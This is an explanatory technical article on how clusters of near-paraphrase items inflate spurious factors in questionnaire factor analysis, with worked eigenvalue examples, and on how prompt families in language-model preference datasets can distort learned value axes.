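# Spurious value dimensions from clusters of near-paraphrase items

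## What a bloated specific factor is

A bloated specific factor is a dimension that appears in a factor analysis because the questionnaire covers one narrow subject many times and its other subjects only once or twice. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for explaining many answers by a few underlying traits. The same problem can arise when researchers apply similar methods to people's choices between a language model's responses, since many of the prompts may come from one template.

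Suppose a researcher writes a survey on compassion with twenty items, each a statement that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Fourteen items cover different subjects, such as giving to charity, visiting the sick, the treatment of prisoners and the admission of refugees. The other six all concern cruelty to animals and are rewordings of one another, such as "hurting animals is wrong" and "people should not cause animals pain". A few thousand people answer, and the analysis yields two dimensions, a broad one on which all twenty items have some weight and a second that consists almost wholly of the six animal items. If the researcher had instead written six reworded items about prisoners and one about animals, the second dimension might well have been concern for prisoners, so the result is weak evidence that people hold two separate values, general compassion and concern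 for animals.

### Factors, components and loadings

A factor analysis usually starts from a table of correlations, one for each pair of items, so twenty items give 190 correlations. The analyst looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced the whole table. An item's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are related. With a single factor and standardised items, the loading is the correlation between them.

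The textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* works through an example with six variables and one factor. The loadings run from 0.9 for the first variable down to 0.4 for the last. If the variables share only this factor, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, so the first and second correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the fifth and sixth at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. In practice, an analyst has only the fifteen correlations and must work back to the six loadings, which is harder.

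Principal component analysis looks similar to factor analysis, and many researchers use the two interchangeably. But a component is a weighted sum of the observed items, with weights that capture as much of their variance as possible, whereas a factor is a supposed cause of the items. On the six-variable table, the first principal component has loadings of 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.69, 0.60 and 0.50. The highest loading is too low and the lowest too high because the method fits all of each variable's variance, including the part that no other variable shares. Factor analysis models only the shared part, and on this table it recovers the original 0.9 to 0.4. Repeated items can distort the results of both methods, since both respond to a block of unusually high correlations.

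### Where an item's variance goes

The square of a loading is the share of the item's variance that the factor accounts for. For the first variable in the chapter's example that is 0.81, which leaves 0.19. Psychometricians call the first part common variance and the remainder unique variance, and the remainder has two quite different things in it. One is error: misreadings, slips, the mood of the moment. The other is specific variance, reliable variation in the item that it does not share with the broader trait. In symbols, a person's answer x to an item is

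x = λg + s + e

where g is the person's position on the broad trait, λ the item's loading, s the item's specific part and e the error.

Invented numbers for the compassion survey show why the distinction matters. Suppose every item has a loading of 0.6 on compassion, so compassion accounts for 36% of its variance. In an animal item, suppose another 40% is specific, reflecting how a person feels about animals in particular, and the remaining 24% is error. If the survey has only one animal item, that item correlates at 0.36 with each of the others, just as they correlate with each other, and we can't separate its specific variance from its error using data from a single sitting.

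With the five rewordings added, all six items reflect the same feeling about animals, so they correlate with each other at 0.36 + 0.40 = 0.76. The variance that was specific to one item is now common to six, and factor analysis models common variance. Whether this variance is large enough to be mistaken for a second value depends on the number of copies, which affects the eigenvalues (the amounts of variance along each principal axis).

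### Local independence

A model with one factor makes a strong assumption, which psychometricians call local independence: among people who stand at the same point on the trait, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. Formally, for items i and j,

P(xᵢ, xⱼ | g) = P(xᵢ | g) × P(xⱼ | g)

The trait has to account for all the correlation between the items. In the compassion survey, it does this for the prisoner and refugee items but not for the animal items. Among people with the same level of compassion, two of the rewordings would still correlate at 0.40 / 0.64, or about 0.63. Correlation that remains after accounting for the intended dimensions is called local dependence.

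Published questionnaires contain plenty of items that could cause this. *semanticfa* (2026), which describes a software package for analysing the wording of scales, identifies pairs such as "I change my mood a lot" and "I have frequent mood swings", or "I have excellent ideas" and "I am full of ideas". A near-paraphrase cluster is a group of items, like these or the six on animals, whose wording and content are almost the same. *Psychometric evaluation of the body uneasiness test in the Arab Gulf region* found statistical evidence of similar overlaps in people's answers. One pair of items was about feeling detached from one's body and feeling that it is not one's own. Other pairs asked separately about the stomach and the abdomen, or the thighs and the legs. Allowing the errors of such pairs to correlate improved the model's fit, because the broader factors had not accounted for everything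 the items shared.

An analyst who makes no such allowance may get an extra factor instead, and nothing in the correlation table marks that factor as suspect. Santiago, Macedo and colleagues (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire*, point out that a cluster of tightly linked items generates the same covariance pattern as a latent variable, whatever process produced the data. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the covariances alone whether six items correlate because they reflect a broad value or because they repeat the same statement in slightly different words.

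### The origin of the term

The idea of a "specific factor" comes from Charles Spearman, who explained scores on mental tests by one general factor common to all the tests and a specific factor for each test. Psychologists usually credit the term "bloated" to Raymond Cattell and cite a 1964 paper by Cattell and Tsujioka, which ranked validity above homogeneity as a goal in building test scales. A specific factor should belong to one item, but it becomes bloated when repeated versions of that item make it look like a factor of general interest.

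Cattell saw factors as real structures in the person that cause behaviour, whereas some psychologists treat them as a convenient summary of the data. A factor that a test writer can create by rewording a question is therefore a particular problem for Cattell's view. *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* notes that he also held that any set of data results from many more factors than there are observed variables, and that the analyst can hope to estimate only the major ones. If that is right, small specific factors are present in every questionnaire, and the choice of items partly determines which of them appear in the analysis.

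The warning passed into textbooks, notably those of the British psychometrician Paul Kline. The blog post *The New Psychometrics* (2010) summarises Kline's rules for a sound factor analysis from his 1998 book of that name. One rule is that an exploratory study must sample the full range of variables. His examples there are of under-sampling, where standard tests leave out abilities such as a jockey's rapport with horses, but over-sampling is also a sampling fault.

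Test writers produce such clusters largely because they raise Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of a scale's internal consistency and a common measure of its quality. Alpha rises with the average correlation between items. In the compassion survey, six items from six different subjects would have an alpha of about 0.77, which is respectable, while the six animal items would have an alpha of 0.95. Boyle (1991), in *Does item homogeneity indicate internal consistency or item redundancy in psychometric scales?*, objected to the name "internal consistency" because a high value may only mean that the scale is essentially one item rephrased.

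Later writers have widened the term somewhat. *Maladaptive Variants of Adaptive Traits and Bloated Specific Factors* (2018) defines bloated specific factors as artefacts that emerge when one facet of a broader construct is over-represented. The items need not be near-copies under this definition, and whole scales can also produce such a factor. For example, fifteen scales measuring one kind of self-related problem separated from neuroticism in *Self-pathology, the five-factor model, and bloated specific factors* (2016). Near-paraphrases are the extreme case, in which the over-represented facet is about as narrow as a single question.

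### Redundant items, narrow traits and response styles

It is easy to run the bloated specific factor together with several of its neighbours.

An item is redundant when it adds little or no content to another item. Redundancy is not always harmful. *Development and Validation of a New Measure of Work Annoyance* accepts very similar items in a scale for a narrow trait such as angry hostility, but objects to them in a scale for a broad one such as neuroticism. Six rewordings of one item about animals would make a good measure of attitudes to animal cruelty. They cause a problem when they are mixed with items on fourteen other subjects and the analyst asks how many values the whole set contains.

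A narrow trait, by contrast, is a real characteristic of the people surveyed. Some people care about animals far more than you would expect from their general compassion, and that difference may well show in what they eat and where they send their money. The 0.40 of specific variance in the example represents this difference. A bloated specific factor can therefore reflect a real trait. The mistake is to rank a narrow attitude alongside compassion because the survey happened to measure it six times.

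Response style is also different, since it concerns how people use the answer scale. Some people agree with almost anything, some avoid the extremes, and some have trouble with statements containing "not". The resulting factors tend to group items on different subjects, such as all the negatively worded ones, whereas repeated content groups items on one subject. *Disentangling Wording and Substantive Factors in the Spiritual Well-Being Scale* suggests that such method factors may explain some of the extra dimensions earlier studies found in that scale, along with the mixing of religious and nonreligious respondents in one sample. Balancing positive and negative wording may help against a response style, but it would not fix the animal items, which could be half positive and half negative and still be six versions of one question.

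All of these can leave an analyst with more factors than there are broad traits. *Risky Business*, a paper on the factor analysis of survey data, describes how researchers usually then interpret each factor and draw conceptual distinctions that the data do not warrant. But an analyst who dismisses every small factor as an artefact will eventually discard a real one.

### Preference data and value axes

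A record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two or more responses to it, and a person's choice among them. Language model developers collect many such records and often use them to fit a reward model, which predicts the response people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. A single reward model gives each response the same score for everybody, so it treats disagreement between people as noise.

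Much of that disagreement is systematic. Asked about assisted dying, one person may prefer the response that stresses autonomy and another the one that stresses the protection of life, and each may choose in the same spirit on the next ten prompts. Such patterns motivate the search for value axes, which are latent dimensions, learned from responses, along which people or judgments differ. A handful of axes would describe the disagreement compactly. A developer could place a new user on them from a modest number of choices and adapt the model accordingly, or check whose preferences the average overrides. Factor analysis attracted psychologists for the same reason, and the appeal of value axes depends in the same way on the items used. Here an item is a prompt together with its responses. Prompts made from one template, seed or narrow topic form a prompt family, the counterpart of a near-paraphrase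 cluster.

The data come in two layouts. One is a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, so repeated items add columns. Every person has judged the same items, and each cell holds a choice, coded perhaps as +1 for the first response and −1 for the second. Questionnaire data have the same layout, so the analyst can correlate the columns and look for factors as before.

Large preference datasets seldom have that form, because most people see only a small share of the prompts and many prompts go to one person only. Two columns with no people in common have no correlation to compute. The alternative is a long list of comparisons, and it relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, into which a trained model converts a text, such that texts with similar content or style tend to get similar lists. The analyst embeds both responses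 in the context of their prompt and subtracts one from the other:

d = φ(chosen response) − φ(rejected response)

Here φ is the embedding, and d points toward whatever the chosen response had more of. Every comparison has coordinates in the same space, even if no two people saw the same prompt. The analyst may run a principal component analysis on the differences, which finds the main ways in which judgments differ, or may give each person a set of weights on the coordinates and look for the few directions in which those weights vary. Only the second method directly examines differences between people. A prompt family adds a batch of rows to the data, and if its prompts all pose the same contrast, their difference vectors will point in much the same direction.

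### What "spurious" means

A value axis is spurious here if it reflects the sample of items and would vanish or shrink if the items covered the same domain evenly. If the compassion survey kept only one of its six animal items, every pair of the remaining fifteen items would correlate at 0.36, and a single factor with loadings of 0.6 would reproduce the table exactly, leaving no second value to find. Alternatively, the survey could include six versions of an item for each of the fifteen subjects. If the other subjects have as much specific variance as animals do, each would form its own cluster, and concern for animals would be one of fifteen minor factors of similar size.

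A spurious axis in this sense is reproducible, not a chance result. If the researcher gave the original twenty items to another ten thousand people, the animal factor would reappear with nearly the same loadings and a smaller margin of error. To show that the factor is spurious, the researcher would need different items.

The definition depends on the word "evenly", which is hard to apply because it assumes a list of the subjects that make up the domain, and nobody has an agreed list for human values. Cruelty to animals might count as one subject, or as three if farming, laboratory experiments and pet-keeping are listed separately. Six near-identical sentences over-represent their subject on any reasonable list. But if the six items differed a little more, two careful researchers could disagree about whether the axis is spurious without either making a statistical mistake.

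## How repeated items produce an extra axis

Near-paraphrases produce an extra axis because they share their specific variance as well as the broad trait, and every added paraphrase gives that shared part more weight in the correlation table. Recall that an answer is x = λg + s + e, where g is the broad trait, s the specific part and e the error. If every item is standardised to a variance of 1, items on different subjects correlate at λ² and paraphrases at λ² + σ², where σ² is the specific variance. The full correlation table R is then a sum of three parts:

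R = λ²·11ᵀ + σ²·uuᵀ + D

Here 1 is a column of ones, u is a column with a one for each paraphrase and a zero for every other item, and D is a diagonal matrix holding the variance that each item shares with no other. The broad value adds λ² to every cell of the table, while the repeated content adds σ² only to the m × m block for the m paraphrases. The σ² part has a single non-zero eigenvalue, mσ². If σ² is 0.40, six paraphrases about animals give an eigenvalue of 2.40, while a single animal item gives 0.40, in one diagonal cell, even though the respondents feel the same about animals in both cases.

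### A twenty-item example

In this example, the compassion survey again has fourteen items on different subjects and six paraphrases about animals, but slightly lower loadings. Compassion accounts for 30% of the variance in every item, so all twenty measure it equally well. In the animal items, another 40% is specific variance that the six share, and the remaining 30% is error. The six paraphrases therefore correlate with one another at 0.70, and all other pairs of items correlate at 0.30.

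A table for twenty standardised items has twenty eigenvalues that add up to 20, and this table is regular enough that we can find them by hand. Archakov and Hansen (2020), in *A Canonical Representation of Block Matrices*, prove that a correlation matrix built from uniform blocks reduces to a small matrix with one row per block. Items within a block are interchangeable, so an axis that weights them equally needs only one number per block. For a block of n items that correlate at ρ, the diagonal entry is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The entry linking two blocks is the correlation between them times the square root of the product of their sizes. Here the diagonal entries are 1 + 13 × 0.30 = 4.90 for the distinct items and 1 + 5 × 0.70 = 4.50 for the paraphrases, and the linking entry is 0.30 × √84 = 2.75.

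| | Distinct items | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct items | 4.90 | 2.75 |
| Paraphrases | 2.75 | 4.50 |

The eigenvalues of this small matrix are

4.70 ± √(0.20² + 2.75²) = 4.70 ± 2.76

or about 7.46 and 1.94. The other eighteen axes only contrast items within a block, such as one paraphrase with another. Their eigenvalues are 1 − ρ, which means thirteen of 0.70 and five of 0.30. So the table has one large axis, a second that stands well clear of the rest, and then a low plateau, which most analysts would read as two dimensions.

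Keeping only one of the paraphrases leaves fifteen items that all correlate with one another at 0.30. The largest eigenvalue is then 1 + 14 × 0.30 = 5.2, and all the others are 0.7. The second axis disappears, even though no respondent's views have changed.

Real correlations are never this uniform. Cadima, Calheiros and Preto (2010), in *The eigenstructure of block-structured correlation matrices*, treat such blocks as approximations to real tables and examine the robustness of their properties. The exact figures above apply only to the invented example, but a rough block of high correlations has much the same effect as a perfect one.

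### Adding paraphrases one at a time

The test writer chooses how many paraphrases to include. The table below shows the effect of this choice by keeping the fourteen distinct items and varying only the size of the cluster. The last column gives the largest eigenvalue expected by chance from unrelated items and 500 respondents.

| Paraphrases | Items in all | Largest eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Upper edge for random data |
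|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5.20 | 0.70 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.55 | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 17 | 5.96 | 1.34 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 18 | 6.42 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 20 | 7.46 | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 24 | 9.85 | 2.35 | 1.49 |

Three extra sentences about animals are enough to lift the second eigenvalue from 0.70 to 1.58.

Real questionnaires show a similar effect. *Maladaptive Variants of Adaptive Traits and Bloated Specific Factors* reports 25 sets of factor analyses in which the researchers deliberately over-represented one facet of a broad personality trait. In 23 of them, the facet's items separated from the broad trait and formed their own factor. Those items were less alike than paraphrases, so near-copies ought to separate at least as readily.

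### The Kaiser rule

The Kaiser rule, the default in several statistical packages, keeps every axis with an eigenvalue above 1. Each standardised item has a variance of 1, so an axis with an eigenvalue below 1 explains less variance than a single item. In the example, two paraphrases are enough for the rule to keep the animal axis.

The rule has a poor reputation even when no items are repeated, because unrelated items in a finite sample correlate slightly by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1. In *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, Braeken and van Assen (2017) simulated random data with eight or more variables, and the rule found factors every time. They still keep 1 as the minimum eigenvalue in their own method, partly to exclude bloated specific factors. In their illustration, two pairs of items have residuals (what remains after accounting for the intended factors) that correlate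 at 0.4, and the minimum keeps those pairs from becoming factors.

But a minimum eigenvalue of 1 offers little protection. It can exclude the axis produced by a loosely related pair, though not the one produced by six close paraphrases. In the compassion survey, the residuals of two paraphrases correlate at 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57, and their axis just passes with an eigenvalue of 1.05. If the correlation were 0.4, as in the illustration, the eigenvalue would be 0.94 and the rule would exclude the axis.

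### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, replaces the fixed threshold with one based on random data. In a popular version, the analyst takes the table of answers and shuffles each column separately, so that one person's answer on prisoners sits beside another person's answer on refugees. Each item keeps its spread of answers but loses its correlations with the others. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes each shuffled table as a realisation of pure noise. The analyst repeats the shuffle many times and records the eigenvalues each time. If the largest real eigenvalue exceeds the largest eigenvalue from, say, 95% of the shuffled tables, the analyst keeps that axis. The analyst then compares the second real eigenvalue with the second shuffled ones in the same way, and continues until an eigenvalue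 fails the test.

*Re-evaluation of the psychometric properties of ATE following changes in euthanasia regulations* analyzes 778 people's answers to a ten-item scale of attitudes to euthanasia. The researchers compared the eigenvalues with thresholds from 1,000 simulated random datasets of the same size. The largest eigenvalue was 5.139 against a threshold of 1.229, the second was 1.179 against 1.163, and the third was 0.872 against 1.116. The researchers kept two axes because only the first two eigenvalues exceeded their thresholds, the second by 0.016.

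For large tables, a formula can replace the simulation. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, use results from random matrix theory to predict the largest eigenvalue of pure noise. For p standardised items and n people, it lies close to

(1 + √(p/n))²

With twenty items and 500 people, the threshold is (1 + √0.04)² = 1.44, and the animal axis is well above it at 1.94. Strictly, the formula applies to the largest random eigenvalue, and the threshold for the second is a little lower. That makes three paraphrases borderline with 500 people, while four are safely above the threshold.

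Parallel analysis correctly rejects its null hypothesis here, which is that the items are unrelated. The six paraphrases correlate at 0.70 because people read much the same sentence six times and answered consistently. Shuffling the columns removes both this correlation and the correlation due to compassion, so both kinds of axis explain more variance than axes from the shuffled tables. To rule out redundancy as the source of an axis, an analyst would need comparison data in which the paraphrases were still paraphrases but there was no second value. Shuffling cannot produce such data because it does not use the items' wording.

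*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that parallel analysis selects the factors that rise clearly above the noise, provided that the dataset is large and each factor loads on more than a few variables. Separate clusters of variables, each with its own factor, meet these conditions if the clusters grow with the dataset. Mathematically, a large enough block of paraphrases is therefore a legitimate factor.

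Some refinements of the method help an analyst detect weak but real values, but they can also make a cluster of paraphrases more likely to pass as a separate value. Dobriban and Owen describe "shadowing", in which a very strong factor raises the noise threshold and hides weaker ones. They correct for this by subtracting the strong factor before testing the next. Braeken and van Assen also lower the threshold after a large first eigenvalue. In the twenty-item example, their formula gives a threshold of 1.44 × (20 − 7.46) / 19 = 0.95 for the second axis, which they then raise to their minimum of 1.

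In *Quantifying spectral information and redundancy in high-dimensional personality taxonomies*, Gutiérrez, Aluja and colleagues (2026) calculate an effective number of dimensions from how evenly the variance is spread over the eigenvalues, rather than counting axes. For the compassion survey, their formula gives 10.7 for the fifteen-item version and 11.4 for the twenty-item version. The five added paraphrases contribute only 0.7 of a dimension, even though they double the number of axes that the usual rules keep. This is a useful hint of redundancy, but the measure also includes specific variance and error, and Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that it need not match what is psychologically meaningful.

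### Why more respondents do not help

The animal axis is not a chance result, so it would reappear in a larger sample. Adding respondents widens the gap between the second eigenvalue and the threshold. For twenty items, the threshold falls from 1.44 with 500 people to 1.21 with 2,000 and 1.04 with 50,000, while the second eigenvalue stays near 1.94, its value in the whole population.

Smaller clusters can also pass the threshold in large samples. With 500 people, an axis from two paraphrases has an eigenvalue of 1.05, well below the threshold of 1.39. With 50,000 people, the threshold for sixteen items drops to about 1.036, so the pair counts as a dimension. *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* notes that parallel analysis tends to keep more factors in large samples because the random eigenvalues become so small.

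*Validation of the Hungarian FAD-GF and BAFFS in a Multi-Informant Clinical Sample*, a study of questionnaires on family functioning, shows this effect. Parallel analysis suggested five factors for the full sample of 562 people and four for a subsample of 213. The fifth eigenvalue was 0.118 in the full sample, above the threshold of 0.086, and 0.125 in the subsample, below the threshold of 0.137. (Eigenvalues are this small when the analysis leaves out each item's unique variance.) The subsample also had only one member of each family, so the samples differed in more than size. But the fifth factor was retained in the full sample because the threshold was lower, even though its eigenvalue was slightly smaller there.

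### The tilt of the first axis

Dropping a suspect second axis and keeping the first as a measure of compassion does not remove the paraphrases' effect, because they have changed the first axis too.

A principal axis gives each item a weight, and the squared weights add up to 1. With six paraphrases among the twenty items, each paraphrase has a weight of about 0.28 on the first axis and each distinct item about 0.20, so a paraphrase counts for 1.4 times as much as an item on prisoners or refugees. All twenty items measure compassion equally well, but the paraphrases get more weight because favoring highly correlated items increases the variance that the axis captures.

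The cluster's share of the squared weight on the supposed compassion axis is 7% with a single animal item, 31% with four paraphrases, 46% with six and 66% with ten. It passes half at seven paraphrases, when the cluster's entry in the small matrix exceeds the distinct items' 4.90. With ten paraphrases, two thirds of the axis comes from one question about animals. The second axis then mainly reflects the other fourteen subjects, so an analyst who dropped the second axis as the artefact would discard the wrong one. Repeated comparisons can tilt the leading axes of embedding data in a similar way.

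Near-paraphrase items can also distort a factor analysis. *Dimensionality and scale properties of the Edinburgh Depression Scale (EDS)* fitted a single factor to ten items answered by people with type 2 diabetes. Two items, with loadings of 0.82 and 0.81, correlated more strongly than the factor could explain. When the researchers dropped either item, the other's loading fell to 0.64. The ten-item model had otherwise fitted well, and because it had only one factor, there was no extra axis to reveal the problem.

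### Why high reliability is no defence

A researcher may defend the cluster by pointing to its Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of how much of the variance in a total score comes from whatever the items have in common. For k standardised items with an average correlation of r, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the six paraphrases this gives 4.2 / 4.5 = 0.93, compared with 0.72 for six distinct items. Reaching 0.93 with distinct items would take 33 of them.

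But the six paraphrases share a specific attitude to animals as well as compassion. In their total score, compassion accounts for 40% of the variance, the attitude to animals for 53%, and error for 7%. Alpha counts the 40% and the 53% together. In a total of six distinct items, compassion accounts for 72% of the variance, so that total is a much better measure of compassion, even though it is less reliable.

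Adding five paraphrases to the fifteen items also raises alpha for the whole survey, from 0.87 to 0.91. But compassion's share of the variance in the total score falls from 87% to 82%, and the share due to animals in particular rises from 0.5% to 10%. A researcher who chose between the two versions by alpha would therefore publish the longer one, even though its total score measures compassion less well.

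Alpha is also closely related to the Kaiser rule. Braeken and van Assen explain that Kaiser justified the rule partly on the grounds that a factor has positive reliability, in alpha's sense, only if its eigenvalue exceeds 1. The two checks can therefore miss the same problem, and a cluster that passes both has not passed two independent tests.

### What rotation does to the two axes

Analysts usually rotate the axes before interpreting them. On the first unrotated axis, all items load positively, at 0.76 for each paraphrase and 0.53 for each distinct item. The second axis is a contrast, with loadings of 0.42 for the paraphrases and −0.25 for the distinct items. The second axis is awkward to name, and a careful reader might wonder why concern for animals should be the opposite of concern for prisoners.

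Varimax, the most common rotation, keeps the axes at right angles and turns them until each item loads mainly on one. The paraphrases then load at 0.82 on their own axis, the animal axis, and at 0.27 on the other, while the distinct items load at 0.18 and 0.56. Together the axes still account for 9.40 units of variance, but the split changes from 7.46 and 1.94 to about 4.54 for the animal axis and 4.86 for the other. The solution now appears to contain two values of nearly equal importance, one of them based on a single question, instead of one dominant value and one minor one.

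Rotation evens out the variances of any pair of unequal axes, whether or not there is a redundant cluster. *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* applies it to eight body measurements. Before rotation, a large factor for overall size has a variance of 4.43, and a small one separating height from width has a variance of 1.52. Varimax turns them into "lankiness" and "stockiness", with variances of 3.34 and 2.62. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so the evenness of rotated axes is weak evidence of how many broad traits there are.

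An oblique rotation lets the axes correlate. In the compassion survey, it can run one axis through the paraphrases and another through the distinct items, with a correlation of 0.59 between them. A researcher could easily report the two axes as related but separate values. *Psychometric evaluation and Rasch analyses* describes a similar choice for a five-item anxiety scale. A one-factor model with an extra correlation between two of the items fitted exactly as well as a model with two factors that correlated at 0.71, so the researchers chose the single factor on conceptual grounds.

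### When repetition adds no axis

These effects depend on the paraphrases sharing specific variance. Suppose instead that people have no particular feelings about animals beyond their general compassion, so that the 70% of the variance in each animal item not due to compassion is all error. The six paraphrases would then correlate at 0.30 with each other, as all the other items do. The twenty-item table would have one eigenvalue of 6.7 and nineteen of 0.7, with no second axis and no tilt in the first. Repetition would help somewhat, because averaging over more items reduces error.

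However, a large cluster can produce an extra axis from fairly little shared specific variance. With six paraphrases and fourteen distinct items, the second eigenvalue exceeds 1 once the shared part reaches about 9% of each item's variance, and it exceeds 1.44 at about 23%. A cluster of only two needs about 35% to exceed 1. The shared part might reflect an attitude to the subject or just a common reaction to a phrase.

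Even without any shared specific variance, repetition gives a topic more weight in the total score. Six of the twenty items concern animals, so they supply 30% of the possible points, whereas one animal item among fifteen would supply 7%. If a translator uses a milder word for "pain" in all six, everyone who answers in that language may agree a little more readily. The shift adds no variance or axis within that group, but it raises the group's average total by six times as much as a single mistranslated item would.

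## How prompt families shape axes learned from preference data

The writer of the compassion survey can count the animal items, but a preference dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of prompts from thousands of people, and often nobody has decided how many should be about each subject. Prompt families still form without this planning. Their effect depends on the method used to find axes, because a repeated prompt can add a column to a table, a row to a list or a term to a sum.

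### Where prompt families come from

Many families arise because users ask the same things. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 of these comparisons from May to December 2024. Judged by embedding similarity, about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day, and the rest resembled at least one.

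Arena traces most of the repeated prompts to three habits. Some people just say hello, and variations on "hi" in several languages make up 2.1% of the data, or about 7,500 battles. Others test the models with well-known questions that models often get wrong, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry" or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. These questions come in bursts when a company releases a new model, and the share of fresh prompts fell sharply in the week of August 8, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Others give the same prompt to one pair of models after another on the same day. The 75% figure does not count these as repeats because it compares each prompt only with those from earlier days. Removing same-day repeats raises the unique share to 80%, but their exact number is unclear because Arena gives 65% once as the share of prompts already seen and once as the share of unique prompts.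 Arena welcomes same-day repeats because one voter then judges many models on the same question, but for someone looking for value axes, they are a batch of comparisons by one person on one subject.

Researchers who collect preferences also steer people towards certain subjects, often for good reason. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. They wanted conversations on subjects people would disagree about, so they asked each participant for six: two about anything, two about something important to the participant's values, and two about something controversial in the participant's community. Participants wrote their own prompts, but 70% of the opening prompts fell into 22 topic clusters, so the average cluster had about 3% of the prompts, or 250 conversations. Conversations lasted 3.4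 turns on average, and participants scored new responses at every turn, so a single conversation provides several comparisons by one person on one subject.

Machine-written prompts can be even more repetitive, since a developer can fill one template with a hundred different names or have a language model reword one seed question. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) used a language model and manual filtering to get questions where values should differ between centuries, such as those about gender roles, marriage and religion. The demonstration was small, but the same procedure on a large scale could easily produce hundreds of questions on each of a few subjects.

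### Repeated columns

If many people judge the same prompts, the data form a table of people by items, and repetition works as it does in a questionnaire. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe the usual way to factor such a table when most of its cells are empty. Let P hold the scores that N people would give to M responses. The analyst assumes that

P = WR

where R has only a few rows, say B of them, and W has B columns. Each row of R is an axis, which lists how every response scores on it, and each row of W holds one person's weights on the axes. People reveal their choices and not their scores, so the analyst needs a rule that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person who scores two responses at p₁ and p₂ chooses the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(p₁ − p₂)). The analyst then looks for the W and R that make the recorded choices most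 probable.

A prompt family adds nearly identical columns to P. An axis that fits one of them fits them all, so it improves the fit several times as much as an axis for a subject with one prompt. Suppose everyone judges the same twenty prompts, and six of them come from one template about abortion. If the judgments correlate as the answers did in the compassion survey, the second eigenvalue is again 1.94.

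Empty cells complicate this, because a family can show up as a difference between people only if some people judge two or more of its members. If each person judges five of the twenty prompts at random, nearly half of them will see at least two from the family, and the analyst can see that each person's judgments of those prompts agree more closely than the broad value predicts. If nobody sees more than one, the analyst cannot separate the specific variance from error, just as with a single animal item. Repeats by the same person, like those on Arena, therefore matter more here than the same number of repeats by different people.

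Studies of taste often have few missing ratings. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, learned shared axes from ten public datasets. In one of them, 2,501 people rated the same 102 faces for attractiveness. In one group that rated artworks, 28% of people leaned the opposite way from the majority on an axis from abstract to figurative. The proportion was much smaller when different people judged the same works, so the apparent importance of an axis can depend on who the raters are as well as which items they rate.

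### Repeated rows

Most people in a large preference dataset have no prompts in common, so analysts often work with differences between response embeddings. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, using 550,000 comparisons, some judged by humans and some by GPT models. The embeddings came from fixed language models, the smallest of which produced 2,048 numbers per response. They ran a principal component analysis on the differences and used each principal axis as a small reward model, or "head", which scores a response by its position along the axis. The set of heads is called a Decomposed Reward Model.

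Repetition adds rows to this analysis. Suppose that a prompt family makes up 5% of the comparisons and that its difference vectors all lie close to one direction, with a variance of 30 along it. In the other 95%, the variance along that direction is 1, as it is along every other direction. The variance in the whole dataset is the weighted average:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 0.95 + 1.5 = 2.45

At 1% of the comparisons, the same family gives 0.99 + 0.30 = 1.29.

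| Family's share | Comparisons out of 550,000 | Variance along its direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 550 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 5,500 | 1.29 |
| 3% | 16,500 | 1.87 |
| 5% | 27,500 | 2.45 |
| 10% | 55,000 | 3.90 |

In preference data, a prompt family's effect depends on its share of the dataset, rather than on the number of copies as in a questionnaire. Doubling the dataset with the same mix of prompts reduces chance variation, which is already small, but leaves every figure in the last column unchanged. With 2,048 coordinates and 550,000 comparisons, the formula for the largest eigenvalue of pure noise gives 1.13. The family's eigenvalue exceeds that even when the family makes up less than half a percent of the data. Real embeddings vary much more along some directions than others, so a real family would have to stand out against a less even background.

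A broad value could also affect every comparison outside the family, with a variance of 2 along its own direction, at right angles to the family's. It would rank above the family when the family's share is 1% and below it at 5%, with the order changing at about 3.5%. An analyst who ranks axes by variance would therefore reverse their order of importance if a few more percent of the prompts came from one template.

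If the two directions are not at right angles, the family also shifts the leading axis towards its own direction. When they are 60 degrees apart, a family that makes up 1% of the comparisons moves the leading axis 8 degrees away from the broad value. A family that makes up 5% moves it 40 degrees, which leaves it only 20 degrees from the family's direction, so a name based on the broad value would no longer fit.

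A prompt family's variance depends on the responses as well as the prompts. Two replies to "hi" are usually much alike, so the greetings on Arena might produce no axis despite their 2.1% share. A prompt about abortion that one model answers and another declines gives a long difference vector, and a few thousand of these could strongly affect the learned axes.

### Agreement can also produce an axis

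An axis from this method need not reflect disagreement between people. Variance depends on squares, so a difference vector and its opposite count the same. If people split evenly over the responses in the 5% family, half the vectors point one way and half the other, and the variance is 2.45. If everyone makes the same choice, all the vectors point the same way, and subtracting the overall average, as principal component analysis normally does, lowers the variance only to about 2.38. The strawberry question could therefore produce an axis even though nearly everybody prefers the correct count.

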